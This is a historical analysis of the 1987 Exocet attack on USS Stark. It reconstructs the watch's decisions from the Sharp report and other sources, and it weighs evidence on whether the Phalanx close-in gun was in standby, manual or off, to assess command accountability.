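# Accountability for not enabling automatic defences: the attack on USS Stark, 1987

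## The ship, its mission and its chain of command in May 1987

USS Stark, an American frigate, was on patrol in the central Persian Gulf when an Iraqi fighter aircraft hit it with two Exocet anti-ship missiles shortly after nine in the evening of 17 May 1987. Thirty-seven sailors died, and *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) puts the number of wounded at 21. The crew fired none of the ship's weapons, including the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Navy reports call it CIWS, for close-in weapon system. It was in standby, with power on but not set to engage.

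To judge when a commander is answerable for leaving an automatic defence off, we have to separate accountability, which is having to answer for an outcome because of one's post, from culpability, which is personal fault such as negligence. We also have to stay within what the Navy held against Stark's officers. They accepted accountability for a lack of readiness and for inadequate protective measures. The idle gun was part of that, but no known charge concerns its setting alone.

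### The war at sea and the American patrol

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Two years later it declared an exclusion zone in the northern Gulf and began attacking Iranian shipping there, and in 1984 it widened the campaign to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran could not do the same, because Iraq by then exported most of its oil by pipeline. Iran instead attacked neutral ships, especially those trading with Kuwait, which was helping to pay for Iraq's war. *War in the Persian Gulf* (1987), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff report, lists 314 attacks on ships between 1981 and March 1987, 219 of them by Iraq. The yearly total rose from 47 in 1985 to 107 in 1986.

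American warships had been in the Gulf since the late 1940s as the Middle East Force, which for many years had only a flagship and two combatants. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger (1987), in *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf*, described their posture as defensive and the United States as neutral between Iran and Iraq. He listed the dangers as Soviet influence and Iranian intimidation of the smaller Gulf states. In March 1987 Washington agreed to put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and protect them, but the escorts did not begin until July, and in May the frigates were still mostly watching. On 17 May Stark left Bahrain for a radar picket station, where a ship extends the force's view of the air. Its crew exchanged tracks by data link with the destroyer USS Coontz, the flagship and an AWACS, an American radar aircraft flying from Saudi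 Arabia.

The United States was officially neutral but leaned towards Iraq. The two countries had restored diplomatic relations in 1984, and the states the Americans had come to reassure were backing Iraq. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute in 1988 described Iraq as "practically an ally" and reported that AWACS operators labelled Iraqi strike aircraft "strike support general" where they might have used "hostile". On the night of the attack the label was "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the Pentagon narrative reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says*.

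According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, Iraq flew 330 anti-shipping missions in the nine months before the attack and struck 40 ships. Iraqi aircraft had fired more than 100 Exocets in the Gulf, the article says. But until then, neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship.

*No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018), a history by the Navy's history director, describes a typical Iraqi night strike. A Mirage F-1 with an Exocet flew south along the Kuwaiti and Saudi coast, refuelling from a second Mirage on the way. At a planned point the pilot switched on the radar, turned east towards Iran, descended and accelerated, then locked on to any large radar echo inside the exclusion zone and fired. Pilots were supposed to identify the target first, but few did. If this account is right, the safety of American ships depended less on Iraqi goodwill than on being outside the zone and on each pilot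 navigating accurately.

Middle East Force staff warned Stark's leaders about the risk of attack before the ship entered the Gulf, according to the Sharp report (U.S. Navy, 2018). Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed this formal investigation on 12 June 1987, and the Navy later released it with large parts blacked out. On 28 February, staff officers told the ship's leaders that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. They also explained how to recognise an Iraqi attack profile. Iraqi aircraft flew such profiles unusually far south on 13 and 14 May. Messages about these flights reached the ship, and its commanding officer attended a briefing on them on 16 May. Two more briefings followed on the morning of 17 May.

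According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, one of the week's flights, a Mirage, came close to the American destroyer Coontz three days before the attack. At 39 miles the crew asked the pilot for identification, and while they waited they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The pilot never turned towards them, so they did not have to decide whether to shoot, but their preparations showed what a ready ship could do in a few minutes. Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff heard of a nearly identical approach to an American frigate two days before the attack, which may be the same event.

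Air attack was only one of the force commander's concerns. The article names mines and "political incidents" as the overriding ones before 17 May, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft would have been an especially serious political incident. The concern about mines was justified. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *tanker war* (1988), the first mine attack of 1987, on a Soviet-flag ship chartered to the Kuwaitis, took place near Kuwait within a day of the attack on Stark.

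### The ship and its defences

Stark belonged to the Oliver Hazard Perry class. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*, the Navy's official history of the ship, gives a length of 445 feet and a complement of 215. The Navy commissioned it in 1982 and had sent it to the Gulf once before, in 1984. On that deployment, a team from an earlier crew boarded a Greek tanker that had been hit by an Iraqi missile of the type that later struck Stark. The missile had not exploded, and the team photographed the damage and collected fragments.

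The defences against air attack lay in layers:

- The Standard missile was the long-range weapon, and in the U.S. Naval Institute article's judgment it could have served only against the aircraft, not against the Exocets.
- The 76 mm gun fired rapidly at closer targets, provided the ship's heading gave it a clear line of fire.
- Chaff launchers threw up clouds of radar-reflecting material to draw a missile off, but a sailor had to go on deck to arm them.
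- The Phalanx was the last layer, and it could fire without a further human order only in automatic mode.

Two sensors mattered most for warning: an air-search radar, and a receiver that picked up and classified other people's radar signals.

The Exocet is a French-made missile that homes in on its target by radar and flies just above the sea, so a ship's radar has little time to detect it. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's account, a lookout saw one approaching Stark about 15 feet above the water. The Sharp report put the missile's nominal range at 38 nautical miles, so an aircraft could fire it from well beyond the sight of anyone on deck.

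### The watch and the chain of command

Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the ship and was in charge whether or not he was present when a decision had to be made. The crew handled air defence from the combat information center, where they ran the ship's sensors and weapons. Brindel could not be there at all hours, so the tactical action officer on watch directed the sensors and weapons for him. On the evening of 17 May this was Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, whom Brindel had certified in writing as qualified for the post. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency and to take over from him if necessary.

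The weapons control officer and the Phalanx operator served under Moncrief. The weapons control officer, an ensign, worked the console for assigning weapons to targets and was also the watch officer for the whole combat information center. The Phalanx operator, an enlisted fire control technician, was also responsible for a fire control radar, which aims weapons. The Sharp report contains the written qualifications of both Moncrief and the ensign, so it would be hard to blame the outcome on either officer's lack of formal qualifications.

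The ship was in Condition III, a state of readiness in which about a third of the crew is on watch at battle stations while the rest work or sleep. A crew cannot stay at general quarters, with everyone at battle stations, for weeks of patrol. Condition III is meant to keep every sensor and weapon station manned so that the ship can begin to fight while the others get to their posts. The officers disagreed about which grade of Condition III the ship was in. Brindel believed it was Yellow, while Moncrief and the weapons control officer believed it was White, a lower state of alert. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the weapons control officer had therefore not set up his console for Yellow.

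Condition III is better supported than Condition IV (ordinary peacetime steaming), which Cox gives. The Sharp report's findings rest on testimony the officers gave within weeks of the attack, whereas Cox wrote three decades later and misdates the attack to March. The disagreement over White and Yellow matters more, because a ship is not at the readiness its commanding officer ordered if the people at the consoles think it is at a different level.

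Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen commanded the Middle East Force, which included the Stark, from the flagship La Salle at Bahrain. He answered to General George Crist of the Marine Corps, head of Central Command in Florida, who answered to the Secretary of Defense. Reports between Crist and the Secretary passed through Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Navy's own hierarchy, under the chief of naval operations, Admiral Carlisle Trost, supplied the ship and its crew, but operational orders in the Gulf came through Crist and Bernsen.

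### Three inquiries

Almost everything known about the evening of the attack comes from three inquiries that opened within weeks, and what their evidence can prove varies considerably.

Crist appointed Sharp on 19 May. With a team of six officers, Sharp held formal hearings in Bahrain from 26 May to 5 June, on ships moored next to the damaged frigate. He named four officers as parties, meaning that their own conduct was under examination: Brindel and Moncrief, plus the executive officer and the watch officer of the combat information center. The team built its minute-by-minute chronology from testimony and from radio traffic recorded by another frigate, USS Stephen W. Groves, and moved some of the recorded times by a minute to make the sources agree. The chronology is the best available evidence for the order of events, but it is not precise enough to support an argument that depends on a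 few seconds. The officers who testified also knew that their careers might depend on what they said.

The larger difficulty is that the Navy released most of the findings of fact in 2018 but blacked out Sharp's opinions about what the facts meant and who was at fault. In their endorsements (the written approvals or corrections that senior officers add as an investigation moves up the chain of command), Crist and Trost each accepted the findings with exceptions, but those exceptions are also blacked out. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes some of Sharp's opinions from an unclassified version, including a criticism of Brindel's leadership. Trost's endorsement also approved of the focus on Stark and noted that others were examining the chain of command separately, so the Sharp report is a poor guide to whether Bernsen or Crist shared the fault.

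Staff of the House Armed Services Committee were in Bahrain at the same time, for about three days. On the advice of counsel, the four parties declined to make statements to them. The committee's 30-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) therefore draws only on enlisted sailors, so the U.S. Naval Institute article ranks it below Sharp's work. That ranking seems right for anything the officers knew, intended or ordered, but less obviously so for what happened at the consoles, where enlisted sailors, including the Phalanx operator, did much of the work.

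Rear Admiral David Rogers led the American side of a joint inquiry with Iraqi officials in Baghdad into how the pilot had come to attack. The team never interviewed the pilot. His superiors relayed that he had relied on radar alone, had heard no warning and had believed the target was inside the Iranian exclusion zone. According to the Los Angeles Times, Iraq put the ship 20 to 25 miles further east than the Americans did. The evidence for the American position is much stronger, with support from Stark's own tracking data, the AWACS and two other ships. Rogers did not assess the crew's performance or the ship's defensive equipment, so the phrase "all weapons systems operational" in his account is not evidence of how the Phalanx was set.

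The accounts also use different time zones. Sharp used local time and put the first hit at 21:09. The Baghdad narrative puts it at about 22:10, and the Naval History and Heritage Command at about 18:10. The Navy history appears to use Greenwich time, because a radio message that Stark's crew stamped 18:02 Greenwich appears in Sharp's chronology just after 21:00. After adjusting for the time zones, the three accounts agree on the time of the hit to within about a minute.

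## Reconstructing the hour before the missiles struck

Stark's officers had more than an hour's notice of the aircraft. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, an AWACS passed the track to the ship at 20:00 local time, and Brindel knew of it by 20:05, when the aircraft was about 200 nautical miles away. The table is based on the timed findings in the U.S. Navy's Sharp report, except for the lock-ons and the first launch range, which come from the Institute's article because the Navy blacked out much of what Sharp found about them. The last column is an inference from each person's authority and equipment, not one of Sharp's findings. Distances are in nautical miles.

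| Time | Event | Who knew what | Action then open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Brindel visits the combat information center and tells Moncrief to keep a close eye on the track | Both know the aircraft is Iraqi and heading south, and that recent flights have gone further south | Brindel could raise readiness or set a range at which the watch must call him |
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet | The senior fire control technician gives permission; Moncrief and the ensign do not know | The technician could find a relief or tell Moncrief |
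| 20:55 | Brindel, on the bridge, asks why the ship has no radar picture of the aircraft | Brindel knows it is flying an attack profile towards the ship | The watch could change the radar's range setting, and does |
| 20:57 | Brindel goes to his cabin | He does not know whether the radar has found the aircraft | He could wait for the answer or go to the combat information center |
| 21:02 | The aircraft's radar locks on for several seconds; an operations specialist predicts that it will pass 4 miles away | Moncrief knows both facts; Brindel knows neither | Moncrief could hail the aircraft, call Brindel and have the chaff armed |
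| 21:03 | The specialist asks to warn the aircraft, now 43 miles away; Moncrief answers "No, wait" | Moncrief knows the range and the predicted track | Moncrief could allow the call |
| 21:04 | The executive officer comes in on other business | He does not ask about the aircraft | He could ask for a report, call Brindel or take over |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship at 32.5 miles | The radar shows the aircraft, but nobody notices the turn | Moncrief could hail, turn the ship, aim the fire control radar and ready the weapons |
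| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile from 22.5 miles; Moncrief notices the turn | A lookout sees a light and takes it for a surface contact; nobody knows of a missile | The same steps, with about two minutes left |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires again; Stark makes its first radio calls; the aircraft's radar locks on again | Moncrief knows that the aircraft is approaching, but not that it has fired | He could sound general quarters and use whatever weapons were ready |
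| 21:09 | Two missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart | The bridge and a telephone talker hear of a missile; Moncrief does not | Only a weapon that was already prepared could help |

### From the first report to radar contact

Brindel's order at 20:15 let Moncrief decide when to call him. According to Cox, Brindel wanted to be told if the aircraft developed into a threat, so someone in the combat information center first had to recognise the threat. If he had set a fixed range, the watch would have had to call him when the aircraft reached it, whatever they thought of the pilot's intentions.

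The crew was also occupied with a full-power engine run, which began at 20:24. Brindel reached the bridge at about 20:31. Sharp found that by about 20:45 Brindel knew the aircraft was some 120 miles to the north-west and flying a ship attack profile towards Stark. The destroyer Coontz was reporting the aircraft's position every three to five minutes, and Brindel wanted to know why Stark's radar did not show it. In the combat information center, an operations specialist reached over the air tracker's shoulder and switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile mode. The radar detected the aircraft at 70 miles at about 20:58.

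By then Brindel had left the bridge for his cabin, after the engineers reported that the power run was short and not entirely successful. Nobody told him afterwards that the ship had radar contact or had picked up the aircraft's radar, so his absence mattered more with each new report to Moncrief. The last he had heard was that an Iraqi aircraft was closing and that his watch could not see it. Even this incomplete information gave him a reason to stay near the radar or insist on an answer.

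Two weapons stations in the combat information center were also unstaffed. The senior technician who let the Phalanx operator leave at 20:50 did not send anyone to find him until about 21:04. The weapons control officer's console was empty because the ensign assigned to it was also supervising the room. Moncrief could have discovered either gap by asking who was at the weapons stations, and he had time to fill both while the aircraft was still outside missile range.

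### The first lock-on and the request to warn

A radar in search mode sweeps across the sea, so a ship's receiver picks it up at intervals. When the radar locks on, it follows one target and supplies the range and bearing that a weapon needs. Stark's receiver could identify the Cyrano IV, the radar carried by Iraqi Mirages, and its operator could tell search from lock-on. Moncrief learned at 21:02 that the radar had locked on to the ship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

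A lock-on shows that a pilot is interested in a particular target, but not that he is about to fire, though *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a 2026 MiGFlug article, treats it as unambiguous. The ranges at 20:58 and 21:03 imply that the aircraft was about 48 miles away at 21:02, beyond the Exocet's nominal range of 38 miles. Moncrief could reasonably conclude that no missile was coming at that moment, but not that the aircraft was harmless, since it was on an attack profile and about to come within range.

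Accounts of the aircraft's radar differ. In the Pentagon narrative reported by the Los Angeles Times, the crew first detected the radar at 27 miles, judged it to be in search mode, and reported a lock-on only in the last minute or so. Cox puts the first detection at about 70 miles, also in search mode. The best evidence for two lock-ons is a radio message at 21:09, before any inquiry, in which the executive officer began to tell the flagship that the aircraft had "locked-on to" Stark twice. The time of the first lock-on comes from the Institute's article, and the message does not confirm it.

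At 21:03 the operations specialist asked Moncrief for permission to send the standard warning on the military air distress frequency. Moncrief told him to wait. According to a June 1987 news story reprinted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), a congressman investigating the attack said Moncrief had dismissed such a suggestion twice. Sharp's released findings contain only one request and one refusal.

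The watch seems to have expected to warn the aircraft eventually. The specialist was already preparing to record data for a report that the Middle East Force required whenever a ship warned an unidentified aircraft. Sharp found that Moncrief gave little or no credence to the possibility of an indiscriminate attack, although the aircraft was known to be able to fire Exocets. On that assumption, there was no hurry to warn it, because it was still outside missile range and Iraqi pilots flew past American ships every day.

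But the aircraft was closing at about five miles a minute. At that rate it crossed the 38-mile line at about 21:04, roughly a minute after Moncrief's answer and three minutes before the first launch. An earlier call might not have reached the pilot, who, according to his superiors, heard neither of Stark's two calls. Even an unanswered call would have been useful, because the force's orders told ships to repeat the request, then warn, then do something else to attract attention. A call at 21:03 would have started that sequence while the watch had time to complete it.

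Moncrief had another chance to act at 21:04, when the flagship's staff asked by radio whether Stark was receiving the details on the track. A crew member told the flagship that it was, and that Stark had the aircraft on radar and evaluated it as an Iraqi F-1. In the released part of the exchange, nobody on either ship proposed any action.

The executive officer came in at about the same time to discuss an administrative matter. The officer he wanted was busy, so he waited near the chart table. Sharp found that the executive officer took no action to learn the tactical situation, although he had the authority to direct Moncrief. He was the only officer in the room senior to Moncrief, and he would have learned about the lock-on and the predicted track by asking a single question.

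### The missed turn

At 21:05 the aircraft turned towards Stark at a range of 32.5 miles. From then on, its bearing (its direction from the ship) hardly changed while its range fell. Sailors learn this pattern as the sign of a collision course, because the bearing of an object that will pass to one side gradually shifts as it approaches.

For an aircraft on a straight course, the estimated rate of shift in its bearing, in radians per unit of time, is the predicted passing distance multiplied by the aircraft's speed relative to the ship, divided by the square of the range. At five miles a minute and a range of 32.5 miles, the bearing would shift by about one degree a minute for an aircraft due to pass 4 miles away, and about three degrees a minute for one due to pass 11 miles away. After a turn straight towards the ship, the rate would fall to nearly zero.

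Sharp's report gives two distances at which the aircraft was expected to pass the ship. In the findings of fact, the operations specialist told Moncrief at 21:02 that it would pass 4 miles away. In the executive summary, the watch assumed that it would pass no closer than 11 miles. The 4-mile figure is better supported, because its time and speaker are recorded and a page of testimony supports it. *USS Stark, On Fire* also describes the aircraft as pointed four miles off the ship's port beam. The 11-mile figure may be an earlier estimate, because the summary applies it to the time when the aircraft first began closing, and the pilot changed course several times. Sharp did not reconcile the two figures in the parts of the report that the Navy released.

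Which distance is right affects how we judge the watch. If the aircraft was on course to pass 4 miles away, the pilot needed to turn only about seven degrees to point at the ship, and a tracker could easily miss that. But the watch would have known for three minutes that the aircraft was coming almost straight at them. If it was on course to pass 11 miles away, the turn was about 20 degrees, and missing it is harder to excuse, but the earlier track was less alarming. The ship was in danger either way, because both courses passed well inside Exocet range.

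The watch also had a surface contact to consider. The surface tracker reported it at about 21:00 and again at 21:04, with a predicted closest approach of only 1,000 yards, but it later proved false. The automatic tracking equipment for the air-search radar was out of order, so the crew depended more on the air tracker's attention. He tracked the aircraft continuously from 21:01 until the first missile hit, so the information needed to see the turn was available in the room at the time.

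### The last two minutes

Moncrief noticed the change of course on radar at 21:07 and realised that the aircraft would come very close. In his finding on this, Sharp puts the turn about a minute earlier, but elsewhere he puts it at 21:05, so the delay was between one and two minutes. The pilot fired the first missile at about the time Moncrief noticed the turn. Moncrief was responding to an approaching aircraft and did not know that a missile was already in flight.

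Moncrief told the ensign to call Brindel and told the operations specialist to warn the pilot. The ensign rang Brindel's cabin and got no reply, then tried the bridge, but Brindel was not there either. Moncrief next sent the ensign to the weapons control console. The executive officer was sitting there, and the ensign had to ask for the seat before he could begin setting up the console.

The first radio call went out at 21:08, at about the time of the second launch. The operations specialist addressed an "unknown aircraft", gave Stark's bearing and distance from it, and asked the pilot to identify himself. In a second call, 37 seconds later by the Pentagon's account, he also asked for the pilot's intentions. Under the force's orders, the first message should have given the aircraft's own course and speed, so that the pilot could recognise himself, and told him that he was approaching an American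 warship in international waters. The orders also required a stronger message if the aircraft kept coming, warning the pilot that he might face defensive measures, but the specialist never sent it.

Both calls put the aircraft 12 miles away, and their bearings differed by only two degrees. Better wording might have helped a few minutes earlier, but by 21:08 it could not have stopped the first missile, and probably not the second.

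According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the second lock-on came at about this time and lasted seven to ten seconds. An electronic warfare technician asked permission to arm the chaff launchers, went out on deck and armed them in about 45 seconds. He and the ship's other electronic warfare operator saw no missile warning on their equipment. The main operator had switched off the audible missile alarm, which he said went off too easily and distracted him. The receiver may also have misidentified the missiles' radar, since the Navy admitted problems with the receiver's software. Nobody has established which explanation is right.

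Only the lookout gave a clear warning. At 21:07 he saw a bright light on the horizon, which he or the bridge crew took for a surface contact. At 21:09 he called "missile inbound" over a sound-powered telephone. The bridge crew and the telephone talker in the combat information center heard him, but nobody passed the message to Moncrief.

The senior fire control technician locked a radar on to the aircraft at about 10 miles, within seconds of the first hit. The Phalanx was still in standby. General quarters sounded at about the time of that hit, and Brindel left his cabin and reached the combat information center as the second missile struck. Sharp's released findings contain no explanation of why Brindel had not answered the call two minutes earlier.

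### How the story changed after the attack

The first public accounts made the crew's situation look more hopeless than it was. Two days after the attack, Weinberger said it had come immediately after the ship questioned the pilot. A week later he called it a "sneak attack", according to the stories collected by Time. Brindel said that the ship's defences were in order and there had been no time to use them, which the Los Angeles Times reported under the headline *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

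Officials also believed at first that the pilot had fired from about 12 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The figure may have come from Stark's radio calls, which gave the same distance. If he had fired from 12 miles, the warnings would have come before or during the launch. The later reconstruction put the first launch at 22.5 miles and the second at about 15. By June, the Pentagon's account was that the pilot had fired his first missile before Stark's first warning.

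The correction affects the officers differently. It would be unfair to blame Moncrief for failing to act on a launch at 21:07 that nobody in the room had recognised. But the new ranges show that the crew had tracked the aircraft for nine minutes before that launch, and that the ship had been within Exocet range for about three of them. The crew had time to prepare the ship before the watch recognised the danger, but not afterwards.

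The Pentagon's narrative of the Baghdad inquiry closely matches Sharp's times, apart from the one-hour difference in time zone. It puts the aircraft at 27 miles at 22:06. Sharp's range of 32.5 miles at 21:05 and the U.S. Naval Institute article's 22.5 miles at 21:07 imply 27 to 28 miles at 21:06. Accounts of the first impact differ more. Sharp put it at 21:09, but Lieutenant Art Conklin, Stark's damage control assistant, remembered hearing it at about 21:12, as quoted by MiGFlug. Sharp's time is more reliable because his team could compare testimony with recorded radio traffic, while Conklin gave an approximate time from memory.

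### The dispute over the aircraft

Sharp found that a single Mirage F-1 fired both missiles. But the F.1EQ-5, the version of the Mirage that Iraq used for Exocet attacks, normally carried only one. Cooper argues in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* that the attacker was a Falcon 50, a French business jet that Iraq had asked French engineers to fit with the Mirage's radar and two Exocets. On his account, the jet reached Iraq in February 1987 and flew its first combat mission on the night of the attack. Mirages built to carry two Exocets arrived only later that year.

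Cooper's main witness is an Iraqi pilot he does not name. Cooper's theory also appears, with some differences, in The National Interest's *How a Modified Iraqi Falcon 50 Business Jet Nearly Destroyed a US Frigate* (2019), which summarises a book he wrote with Milos Sipos. In that version, the pilot hands the controls to a co-pilot for the attack, and the aircraft launches its missiles from 35 and 24 kilometres (about 19 and 13 nautical miles), both shorter than the American figures. According to MiGFlug, Iraqi television showed a Falcon modified in this way in 1989. The footage is good evidence that the aircraft existed, but it doesn't show that the aircraft was over the Gulf on 17 May 1987.

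The official explanation is that Iraq had modified a Mirage to carry two missiles. The Pentagon was already giving this explanation in June 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*. Cox, who was briefing the Navy's leaders on intelligence at the time, remembers extensive debate about the Falcon. He favours the modified Mirage and suggests the unfamiliar load explains why the pilot had trouble holding a steady altitude. *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*, an article on Military.com, says the Navy's board of inquiry ruled out a Mirage, but Sharp found the opposite.

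The Mirage remains somewhat more likely, because the case for it does not depend on an anonymous witness, but the question is still open. Which aircraft it was makes little difference to what Stark's watch should have done, because the Falcon had the same radar and missiles as the Mirage, and the crew knew the aircraft only as a radar track and a radar signal.

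## Establishing which setting the Phalanx gun was in

Rear Admiral Sharp found that Stark's Phalanx stayed in standby for the whole attack. Other accounts from 1987 and 1988 describe it as in manual mode, being switched from manual to automatic, or off. The setting affects who could be at fault, and when. In manual mode the gun needed only an order to fire, so any failure to use it would have occurred in the last seconds. If it was off, it needed minutes of preparation, and the failure would have occurred earlier in the evening or been part of the ship's routine.

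### How the gun works

The Navy calls successive versions of the Phalanx blocks. Stark almost certainly carried the first, Block 0. According to a technical essay on the website NavWeaps, Block 1 did not go to sea until 1988, on the battleship USS Wisconsin. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, covers Block 0 to Block 1B. Later blocks searched higher in the sky, carried more ammunition and eventually could fire at boats, but the basic sequence stayed the same. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the current gun, lists the same automatic functions.

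In automatic mode, according to NavWeaps, the gun goes through these steps:

1. The search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles.
2. The gun's computer starts a track, which is a running estimate of where the object is and where it is going.
3. The computer tests the track. The object must be getting closer, it must be able to turn so as to hit the ship, and its speed must fall between a lower and an upper limit. The computer ranks the objects that pass.
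4. At about 5 miles, a second radar locks on to the most threatening object.
5. At about 2 miles, the gun opens fire. Block 0 fired 3,000 rounds a minute.
6. The second radar follows the stream of bullets as well as the target. The computer compares the two and moves the gun until they meet, a method called closed-loop spotting.
7. The gun stops when the target disappears from the radar, or when it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. It then engages the next target or goes back to searching.

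The operator can adjust the speed limits. The gun does not read the coded signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, so in automatic mode only the computer's tests keep it from firing on them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the gun also works without help from the ship's other systems. The gun on Stark could therefore detect the missiles even if the crew did not.

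The Los Angeles Times gave the Exocet's speed as about 600 miles an hour. At that speed, a missile covers 10 nautical miles in about 70 seconds and the last 2 in about 14. The bullets' effective range is shorter still. NavWeaps gives 1,625 yards for one type of round, a distance an Exocet would cross in less than six seconds. If the gun needs a human order, it has to come within these few seconds.

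### What each setting leaves to a person

The training text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes the gun's manual and automatic modes. In manual mode, the gun finds the target, tracks it and tests whether it is a threat. The control panel then shows a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator has to fire the gun. In automatic mode, the gun fires without operator action, but the operator can stop it from engaging a target. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a training text on a later model, the Mk 15 Mod 1, calls these the manual and automatic modes for anti-air warfare (AAW). Sharp used the same label when he wrote that nobody had brought the gun to "AAW Manual", so standby, as he used the word, was a step below manual.

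Lieutenant Commander Walter Urban, a Navy spokesman, gave the available figures for how long the changes took. In *Frigate's weapons turned off?*, Thompson quoted him distinguishing a weapon that was "energised", or ready to work at once, from one that was off.

| Setting | What the gun does by itself | What a person has to do | Time before it can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Switch on the power, wait, then choose a mode | Five to six minutes to energise it fully |
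| Standby | Has power but does not engage | Choose manual or automatic | Urban gave no figure |
| Manual | Finds, tracks and assesses targets | Order it to fire | Within five seconds if energised, plus the time the person takes to decide |
| Automatic | The whole sequence | Nothing, unless to stop it | Within five seconds if energised |

The missing figure for standby matters because Sharp found the gun in that setting. A gun that already has power should need much less than the five or six minutes that Urban gave for a cold start. The U.S. Naval Institute article assumes this when it argues that Moncrief should have put the gun on automatic when the aircraft turned towards the ship, about four minutes before the first hit. When Moncrief noticed the turn at 21:07, the watch probably still had time to change the setting if the gun was in standby, but they did not have time if it was off.

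The gun had two control panels, a remote one in the combat information center and a local one near the gun for operational checks. The sailor assigned to the gun was away from the center, but the rest of the watch could reach the controls. Sharp's finding names two people who did not bring the gun to manual mode, Moncrief and a fire control technician, evidently the senior one on watch. Sharp probably would not have named them if he thought only the absent operator could work the panel.

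### Five accounts of the setting

Urban, a Navy spokesman, gave the first account. According to Time, the story reporting that the defences were probably off quoted him speaking on Tuesday 19 May, two days after the attack. He made clear that he was inferring the gun's state from the ship's level of alert: "We don't know for a fact if he had any of his systems energised". He said a commanding officer typically would not have them energised under Condition III. His statement is evidence of what he thought normal, but not of what anyone on Stark did. It also fits poorly with the purpose of Condition III, since a ship that has to start fighting at short notice cannot wait six minutes for a last-ditch gun to warm up.

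Brindel told reporters in Bahrain the next day that the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode, because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He also said that someone was switching it to automatic when the first missile exploded. The first statement deserves more weight, because Brindel commanded the ship and knew what setting he expected. But he could not have seen what was happening at the panel. He told reporters that he had been in the command center during the raid, but he was in his cabin until the first missile hit. He also said that two to three minutes passed between the second radio warning and the first sighting of the missile, while Sharp's chronology puts the interval at about a minute at most. Brindel may have been repeating, in good faith, what shaken men had told him, but his account of the switch to automatic is second-hand at best.

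Doubts about it appeared within days. According to the Los Angeles Times, the investigators in Bahrain told the Pentagon on 22 May that they were focusing on the status of the Phalanx. The newspaper's sources pointed out that even in manual mode the gun's radar should have set off an alarm as a missile approached. Sharp's released findings record no such alarm and no signal to fire. This fits a gun in standby better than one in manual mode, but it doesn't settle the question, because the radar may have missed the missiles for some other reason, or a signal may have gone unnoticed because nobody was at the operator's station.

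By 12 June Sharp had concluded that the gun was in standby "during the entire attack" and that neither Moncrief nor the technician brought it to manual mode, according to the U.S. Navy's report of his investigation. The executive summary describes the gun as "still in stand-by" when the first missile arrived. Sharp also found that neither Moncrief nor the executive officer nor the weapons control officer gave any order to assign weapons or engage the aircraft.

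According to the chronology in the Naval Institute article, published in May 1988, the crew placed the Phalanx in standby at about 21:08, but a later passage on the ship's readiness describes the gun as "turned off". "Turned off" probably means loosely that the gun was not ready to fire. If the gun had literally had no power until 21:08, about a minute before the first hit, then by Urban's figures it would have finished warming up at 21:13 or 21:14, several minutes after both missiles had struck. But the article treats the gun as already searching for targets in standby, which would be unlikely so soon after a cold start. NavWeaps uses similarly loose wording, stating that the Phalanx was in standby and then, a few sentences later, that it failed because it was not turned on.

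Covacevich Castex, a Chilean naval officer, gives another version in *Ataque al USS "Stark"*, which he wrote for his navy's journal in 1988 using press reports, official statements and reference books. He says Moncrief was about two metres from his usual position when he set the gun to manual, roughly a minute before the first hit. This contradicts Sharp, who wrote specifically that Moncrief did not do so. The wording of Sharp's finding suggests that he had considered this claim, or one like it, and rejected it.

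### Why standby is the most likely setting

Sharp's account is the best of the five because he could question the officers as well as the sailors and had technical help. He asked the Naval Sea Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's ships and their weapons, along with Navy laboratories and intelligence agencies, to address several difficult questions, including the condition and operating mode of certain systems on the night of the attack. The Navy blacked out the list of systems, but it very probably included the Phalanx, since the investigators had reported that they were focusing on its status.

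Some physical evidence also survived. The fire destroyed the combat information center, and presumably the remote panel with it, but the space for controlling the gun locally was undamaged, and technicians later traced a wiring fault in the gun. Covacevich Castex writes that the fire destroyed all the ship's magnetic and written records. This cannot be quite right, because Sharp used the engineers' log of speed and engine orders to reconstruct the ship's position. Still, the switch settings may never have been recorded. Sharp cites a named witness and a page of testimony for most events in the combat information center, but for the finding that the gun was in standby he cites two exhibits instead. The released report does not describe those exhibits, so we cannot tell whether they were technical findings, written statements or something else.

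The last exchange in the combat information center also suggests that no one was switching the gun to automatic. At about 21:09 Moncrief answered "Fine" to a proposal from the technician, and the executive officer agreed, saying, "Let him know who we are." The proposal is blacked out, but moments later the technician locked a fire control radar on to the aircraft, so he had probably suggested using the radar to get the pilot's attention. The officers seem to have still been thinking about warning the aircraft off, and the technician was busy with a different system.

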